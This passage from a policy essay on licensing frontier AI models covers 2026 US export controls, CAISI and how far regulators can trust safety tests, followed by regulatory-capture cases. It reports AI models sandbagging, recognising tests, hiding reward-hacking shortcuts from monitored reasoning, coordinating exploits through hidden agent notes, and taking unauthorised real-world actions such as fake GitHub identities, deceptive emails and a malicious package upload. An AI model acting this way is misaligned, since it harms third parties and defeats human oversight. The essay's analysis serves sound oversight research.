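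| Deadline | None; the controls lasted 18 days | None; public release came 13 days after the preview | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Reasons | A private letter, which leaked | None published | No known duty to give any |
| Appeal | No independent appeal; a customer sued | None | None known |

Carpenter and Ezell consider two powers essential to approval regulation, the power to require tests and the power to veto a release. In June 2026, the administration had only the veto. It could block a model through export controls, but no law required the developer to run any particular test first.

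The missing standard caused the most trouble. Anthropic could not know before launch that a narrow jailbreak would cost it both models, and it argued that the same standard, applied across the industry, would essentially halt all new releases. It has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
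- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first point, based on Anthropic's evidence. Officials could use a scale like this to explain their decisions and treat companies consistently. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell frontier models, so a regulator should set the score that justifies blocking a release.

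The examiner's role was also unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee in July that the decision on Fable was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, though they would review an ordinary export licence application (S&P Global, 2026). So a single department could withdraw a model from the world market on an assessment that nobody outside the government could examine. CAISI had also become less independent by November, when its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

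A developer that disagreed with the government had little choice but to negotiate. The executive order states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a company could not sue under it if a review ran past its deadline. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. A company that sued would have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

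The informal process was fairly quick. The 13 days between the preview and public release of GPT-5.6 are about 11% of a 120-day commercial life, and 20 companies could use the model during that time. A statutory agency with a fixed procedure might easily have taken longer. The suspension of Fable lasted about as long but did more damage, because customers had already built the model into their work when they lost it without notice.

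### Licensing in practice, or a voluntary scheme

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these measures together amount to licensing, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. He accepts that no single measure does so alone, and that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos too. He is alarmed that a president can do this in secret and without authority from Congress. He wants a law that allows temporary restrictions on a model but requires disclosure and court review, and he would consider letting Congress overrule the restrictions.

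The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes an FDA for AI, reaches a similar conclusion, calling the reviews "a licensing system in disguise". It considers them worse than a formal system in some ways, because an agency set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what then made them safe enough. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposed licensing in 2023, also sees a "de facto licensing regime".

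The administration replies that testing and meetings are voluntary and that the executive order forbids compulsory licensing. This describes the order accurately. No law required OpenAI to wait for clearance, and it could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

But OpenAI would have been taking a large risk, since Anthropic had lost its newest models two weeks earlier. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in his testimony. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate, he said that any company tempted to skip the order's voluntary process now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models.

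The critics are right about closed models near the frontier, whose developers cannot safely ignore a government request, whatever the order says about permission. But the process was less regular than licensing. A licence applies to everyone in a category and keeps a product off the market until an official acts. In 2026 the government had to notice a model and decide to intervene, and a developer it overlooked could release its model. The MONITOR Act would replace this case-by-case process with a general rule.

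### A review of hacking ability

Officials intervened because of what people might do with these models. The executive order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities", Amazon's finding concerned a user getting around safeguards, and the legal case for the suspension depended on foreign spies getting access. None of the government's published reasons mentions misalignment. The August framework refers to national security risks, which might include misalignment, but no test for it is publicly known.

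A review of hacking ability can still reduce the harm from misalignment, because a model that is poor at hacking would have more trouble escaping its developer's control. But the review would not show whether a capable model was likely to try to escape. A model that attacks only the systems it has permission to attack could get the same high score on the benchmark as one that ignores such limits.

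Behaviour of the second kind was already appearing. In early May, AI agents at OpenAI that were evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to Nolan's account of a talk by OpenAI researchers, the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to this message board.

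In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, weeks after the US government had lifted its restrictions on both models. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute had given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, so customers would not necessarily see the same behaviour. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours but could not fully explain why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets.

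## What a regulator's tests can miss

Testers can tell fairly reliably whether a model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, but not yet whether it would behave well given a real chance to cause harm. A regulator worried about misalignment needs to know both, but would have much the same tests as the developer.

### What a model can do

A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability to do so, whatever its goals. It probably lacks that ability if it keeps failing even with better tools, more time and extra training on similar tasks.

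A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. It might do so if it could tell that a high score would lead to restrictions. Extra training on the task helps with this too, because it rewards the model for trying its hardest, but it may not always work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists the chance that this is wrong among its limitations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also discusses sandbagging in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

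### How a model will behave

Behaviour is harder to test because the situations that matter most are too dangerous to create. Officials cannot give an unapproved model control of a real power grid, for example, so testers have to simulate such situations. In 2025 experiments, models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures in simulated high-stakes tasks, including models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

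A staged test can show that a model has a bad tendency, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model has none, because it may notice the staging and behave better. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now several generations old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

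If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Anthropic conceded in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had raised the same problem in March when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real customers' sessions, but a more capable model may also be better at spotting any remaining artificial details.

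Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although Anthropic acknowledges that the model had clear evidence that it was not. A model that has learned to expect tests may therefore be reckless in the real world without having any hidden plan.

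Even a model that behaves no differently when tested will face situations that no tester tried. If it misbehaves in one task out of 10 million, a set of 10,000 tests has about a 0.1% chance of catching this. But if customers give the model 100 million tasks a day, it will misbehave about ten times a day.

Researchers disagree about how much of the danger lies in such rare cases. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe would be above 10% even if companies only ever built models that do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same discussion, thinks most of the risk comes from models that consistently have large unintended goals. Ordinary testing seems better suited to catching the models Cotton-Barratt describes, unless they hide their goals.

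### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In the August report, Anthropic also argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It thought it very unlikely that the models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It cited its record with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, its knowledge of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought catastrophic harm was only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

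In October, METR staff reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

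Their doubt about the methods matters more for licensing than their agreement about the risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the risk is high. Suppose also that a company's methods give a result of "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low risk" result would then lower the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to 8.6%, so a regulator could learn very little from even a long and careful report.

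A model's limited ability is a better reason for confidence, because tests of ability work fairly well. But this reason will stop applying as models improve. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A regulator that approved models because they were too weak to cause a catastrophe might soon need a different argument, and the review gives little reason to think one is ready.

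Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a chance to notice a bad plan. This only helps if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. An accident at Google shows how training can weaken the connection between the two.

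During training, a model earns a higher score for better work, but it sometimes raises the score by taking a shortcut, such as rewriting the test that checks its code, instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model, according to the passage from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

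During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that go with taking shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's reasoning continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

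A rough way to combine these figures is to treat the 26% rise as a rise in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement, even though the total had risen and the number left out had roughly quadrupled.

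Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic has also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, so avoiding the mistake takes care. A regulator that examined only the finished model could easily read clean reasoning as a good sign, but it would need the training records to know how far to trust that reasoning.

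### A second review with the same tests

A hypothetical example shows how much a regulator's review could add to developers' own tests. Suppose 1,000 models are candidates for release and 50 of them (5%) are dangerous. Developers' tests catch 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. So 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass, and a model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous (20 ÷ 875).

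If the regulator's review misses the same things as the developers' reviews, the same 20 dangerous models pass again. If it is equally good but its mistakes are completely independent of the developers', it catches 12 of those 20 but also flags another 10% of the safe models.

| Review | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
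| Developers only | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Developers, then a regulator with the same blind spots | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Developers, then a fully independent regulator | 8 | About 770 | 1.0% |
| Developers only, with tests that catch 90% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

The two reviews are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will probably pass both. If the regulator caught only 20% of the dangerous models that the developers missed, the chance would fall only to 2.0%, and the regulator would still hold back about 86 additional safe models. Even 1.0% is ten times the approval limit calculated earlier for a model whose possible harm is 1,000 times its benefit.

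The last row shows that one much better test would achieve more than a second independent review. But a regulator doesn't have a much better test than the developer does. It can help mainly by judging the evidence independently, seeing more of it, comparing companies, and requiring more tests when the evidence is poor.

### Independence

An outsider has less reason than the developer to accept a convenient explanation. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but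 would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone.

In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree on this sort of judgement while looking at the same data.

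An outside reviewer may still make the same mistakes as the developer. METR's October reviewers did not work for Anthropic, but everything they knew about the models for that review came from Anthropic's report. To catch dangers the developer missed, a regulator would need some evidence of its own, such as results from tests the developer has never seen. Britain's AI Security Institute found the 19 unauthorised actions with its own tests.

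METR's independence from Anthropic is also open to question. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. The criticism of METR's staff seems inconsistent with their blunt reviews. The criticism of its authority seems right, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

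### Access

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

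Giving outsiders access to a company's records can help before they read anything, because staff preparing the files have to work out what the company holds and may find something it overlooked. In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins described above after an AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

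METR's November assessment also shows a limit of voluntary access. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on data that, by its own account, had several plausible interpretations.

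A government regulator could look at the full evidence and act on it without publishing trade secrets. But it would need a legal right to see training records, internal tests and logs, which is much more than the August framework is known to provide. A regulator with 30 days to examine a nearly finished model would probably not discover an accident like Google's.

### Comparison between companies

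Each developer knows its own models well but sees its rivals' models mostly from outside. A regulator could run the same tests on all of them and notice when one company's results look suspiciously good. It could also warn developers about a shared fault. For example, the same outside partner built the tests involved in all four of Anthropic's break-ins, so any other company that used the partner would want to know about the configuration error quickly.

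METR tried a small-scale comparison of this kind for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. A regulator could require every frontier developer to take part in such an assessment each year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is socially and legally difficult for competitors to share details in private, so they learn mostly from each other's publications. Those publications usually leave out the practical details another company would need to copy a safety method. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

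Over several years, a regulator could also match test results with later incidents to learn which tests predict them. The data would build up slowly because there are only about five frontier developers. Comparing companies' scores only ranks them, so if every model's score on a test is misleading, the best score gives no more assurance of safety than the worst.

### The power to demand more

An invited evaluator can recommend improvements, as METR did when it suggested a larger sample and clearer questions for Anthropic's staff survey. A licensing authority could also keep the model off the market until the company made them.

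This power is useful even if the regulator has no new tests. In the invented example, the developers' tests flag 125 models, of which only 30 are dangerous. Since 76% of the alarms are false, a busy team could easily get used to explaining them away. If developers released half the flagged models, another 15 dangerous ones would get out, and the chance that a released model is dangerous would rise from 2.3% to 3.7%. A regulator could prevent this using the developers' own tests, by holding back every flagged model until the developer had explained the result.

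Officials who demand more tests should specify what they need, because repeating a test that a model can distinguish from real use will produce the same misleading result. They could ask for the test to be rerun in a more realistic setting, for the training history behind a suspicious result, or for a search of logs from real use for the same behaviour.

### The staff to use these powers

All of this requires people who can understand what they see. Putting six people inside each of five frontier developers, as METR has done at Anthropic, would take 30 staff. At $500,000 a year each, including overheads, they would use up CAISI's $15 million budget, leaving nothing for computing power or model testing.

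Even 30 people could read only a tiny part of the evidence. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. Anthropic used Claude to review them, and a regulator would also have to use AI. If officials used a developer's model to check that developer's logs, they might share its blind spots again, so they should at least recheck a sample with another company's model and have people read some transcripts.

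The government could hire outside evaluators to fill the gap, and METR already works inside two of the leading companies. But then one small organisation's mistakes could affect the review of every model, and officials would still need enough expertise to notice them. More money for CAISI would help with all of these problems except its closeness to the White House.

### Better tests, or no approval until they exist

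Supporters of licensing can reply that poor tests are a reason for licensing. At present, a developer that invents a better way to detect misalignment may find only reasons to delay its own product. If it had to prove a model safe before selling it, a better test would be worth a great deal of money. Drug regulators' demands made clinical trials valuable in a similar way.

Cotra's argument supports part of this reply. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to check and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. In her view, the greatest need is for far more concrete evidence about the risk, which could later support shared standards enforced across the industry. A licence could require companies to produce that evidence even before anyone knew how to set a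 pass mark.

One weakness of this reply is that a licence creates demand for tests that models *pass*. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Google's accident shows how training against a measure can unintentionally make it misleading. A regulator should therefore keep some tests secret from developers and reward people for designing tests that find faults.

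Researchers can measure a test's catch rate by planting faults. They train many models to have hidden aims, give each model to a team that does not know its aim, and record how often the teams find it. This gives an actual catch rate to replace the invented 60%. A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in training, so the real catch rate could be lower, but a test that misses planted aims is clearly not good enough.

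The stricter reply is that officials should refuse approval until adequate tests exist, which follows from putting the burden of proof on the developer. Applying this rule to every frontier model would amount to a ban of unknown length, with all the drawbacks of delay, and developers might never be able to prove enough to end it.

Requiring a test of behaviour that reliably finds planted aims is easier to defend for models that may be able to cause a catastrophe. As long as tests of ability show that a model could not cause one even if it tried, officials can approve it without knowing much about its aims. Once a model passes that point, the regulator could restrict it to uses where people can check its work and stop it, and allow wider use only when the developer has such a test. In the meantime, the developer could keep studying the model in isolated systems and would have a strong commercial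 reason to build the test.

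## Capture and political pressure

A regulator with good tests and full access can still approve a dangerous model if its leaders favour the developer or a politician pressures them. *Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Political pressure is a separate problem because it can also lead officials to refuse a safe model.

### Stigler's theory

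In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $1 and hardly notices, while each company gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists to defend the rule.

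Stigler thought that established companies especially valued the government's power to keep out new rivals. He pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states where farmers owned many trucks tended to allow heavier truckloads. States where railways carried freight only short distances, and so competed directly with trucks, tended to set lower weight limits.

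Stigler's theory did not easily explain why Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, when most of the airlines and the trucking industry wanted to keep their protection. Peltzman (1989), who had developed the theory further, argued that it could explain some of this deregulation, but conceded that it fitted trucking badly.

Favourable treatment of big companies doesn't prove capture. Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval produces an advantage for early entrants even when the regulator is neutral, because patients press harder for the first treatment of a disease than for the fifth. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that people diagnose capture too readily. They call for evidence that the industry set out to shift a policy away from the public interest and succeeded.

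Companies can capture an agency without bribing it. The agency may depend on them for information, hire staff from them and get part of its funding from their fees, while their lobbyists press the politicians who control it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so the law lets it delegate work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees could approve designs on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

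The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. FAA rules do not allow one faulty part to cause a catastrophe. But Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as only a "major" failure, assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX found that Boeing never told the FAA about this result, although some of its employees who represented the agency knew.

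Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. Late in development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and it persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

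In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA had mostly failed to detect the danger before the crash, but that December an agency analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA accepted that risk, relying on a warning to pilots and letting the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157.

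A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived such pressure. Better information would not have solved every problem, because House investigators found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing over their own specialists, including on how well to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

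Most designs for approving AI models would also leave much of the testing to the developer. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that officials need to see raw results, including unfavorable ones, and to be told when a design changes after its review. Anyone who checks a model on the government's behalf shouldn't depend on the developer for a promotion. In aviation, a December 2020 law gave the FAA the right to approve individual delegates at large manufacturers and banned companies from interfering with their work.

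### Aducanumab

The FDA had plenty of information about aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. In both, a substantial share of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain.

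In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval, because the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help patients. It had told the advisers that it was not considering amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, and three of them resigned after the approval. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year, and the FDA gave the company until 2030 to finish a confirmatory study.

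Two House committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA's process for approving Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, was "rife with irregularities". FDA and Biogen staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year, and the agency did not keep proper records of all its contacts with the company. They also wrote a briefing document together for the FDA's outside advisers. The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route in about three weeks.

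The FDA defended the decision as scientific and said that its staff often work closely with companies. Capture is not the only possible explanation, because patients' groups had also campaigned hard for the drug and the FDA may have wanted to help desperate patients. In 2023 another drug that removes amyloid won full approval after a trial showed that it modestly slowed decline, which gave the FDA's theory some support. But that trial did not show that aducanumab worked, and Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024.

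A particular worry for AI is that if a model failed a test of its behaviour, officials under pressure could approve it on an easier measure instead, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A licensing law could require officials to name the decisive tests in advance and publicly explain any later change.

### What drug fees have done

Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies for reviewing their drugs and, in return, has agreed to meet deadlines. The application fee is now more than $4 million, and fees pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. Companies pay whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee doesn't directly reward approval.

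Fees sped up drug approvals. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the extra unsafe drugs took away at most 56,000.

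Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but kept their main conclusion. Officials may have hurried these reviews to meet the deadlines, though the drugs could also have been harder to judge.

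Companies also influence the FDA through the terms of the fees, because every five years the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the law. An AI regulator would be more exposed to this influence. If five developers funded a $100 million agency, each would supply $20 million on average. It would be safer for Congress to set the fees and deadlines itself, and to give the regulator enough other money to keep operating if a developer stopped paying.

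### Changing jobs, and lobbying

Bien and Prasad (2016) traced 26 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the agency, and found that 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. The study does not show that this revolving door affects the agency's decisions.

The best evidence that the prospect of an industry job can make officials more lenient comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later moved to private firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps because a tough record demonstrated their skill. The effect seems to depend on what future employers reward. AI developers might value a tester who found serious faults, but they might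 also prefer one who had been easy to work with.

AI developers also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours stronger rules. Such spending would affect a regulator that depends on Congress for its yearly budget, even if no lobbyist contacted the regulator directly.

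### Whether licences protect incumbents

When Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, many critics saw an example of Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. That same month, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. The computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large companies of exaggerating the dangers to avoid competing with open-weight models.

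A licensing requirement can protect incumbents even if nobody intends it to. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, it takes 0.2% of the annual budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that spends $200 million. The larger company can sell its existing models during the review, while a newcomer may have no revenue. Officials will also tend to write tests around the methods they already know, which are the incumbents' methods.

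A high licensing threshold weakens the argument that licences would keep out newcomers. Few newcomers can afford the chips and electricity to train a frontier model anyway, so a licence required only for such models would add little to the barriers they already face. Licensing could do much more damage to competition if Congress set the threshold low, or if officials treated publishing a model's parameters as unacceptable in itself.

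Big developers' later conduct doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which they mainly wanted licences as a shield, because they didn't keep asking for them. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's S.B. 1047, which did not even require approval. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By June 2026, OpenAI wanted a compulsory CAISI evaluation that could not block a model. Anthropic's published framework would let the government act against models with significant catastrophic risk, but Hashim considers the draft bill the company circulated in October much weaker.

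A more cynical reading is that companies like rules that cost their rivals money and dislike rules that could stop their own launches. Compulsory testing fits that preference well if regulators can't veto a release. Legislators should therefore be more suspicious of incumbents' advice on thresholds and vetoes than of their general support for regulation.

### Political pressure in both directions

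The FDA has faced political pressure both to approve drugs and to refuse them. In March 2020, the agency authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after President Trump had promoted it as a treatment. The FDA revoked the authorisation in June because the drug was unlikely to work.

The opposite happened with Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. In December 2003 the FDA's advisers voted 23 to 4 to allow sales without a prescription, but the agency refused in 2004, and congressional auditors found that senior managers had been unusually involved in the decision. In 2011, under a different administration, the health secretary overruled the FDA's plan to lift the remaining age limit. A federal judge ordered the limit lifted in 2013.

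An AI regulator could face political pressure to approve one model and delay another at the same time. A president might want a domestic developer's model released quickly to stay ahead of China, and another developer's model delayed because its chief executive had criticised the government. The regulator could comply with both demands without changing any test results.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to White House antipathy towards Anthropic, and MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted after realising Burns had worked at the company. In a statement to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*,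 the department said only that it had thanked Burns and chosen someone else. The job went to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, criticised the pause in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He noted that CAISI's public reports had exposed security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models.

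CAISI seems to have had little say in the year's biggest decision, the order against Fable and Mythos. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests mattered little. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* adds that Amazon took its concerns about Fable to the Treasury Secretary, who does not oversee AI testing. Amazon sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to guess. Either way, a company with access to a cabinet member could prompt a restriction on another company's product.

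Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July after about three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of CAISI's parent institute took over as acting director (The Daily Signal, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026).

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cybersecurity directors. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month the Associated Press cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports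 that the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research.

Some people quoted there fear that the White House or the industry could get findings softened. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. CAISI needs the money, since according to Transformer its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The companies' own reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

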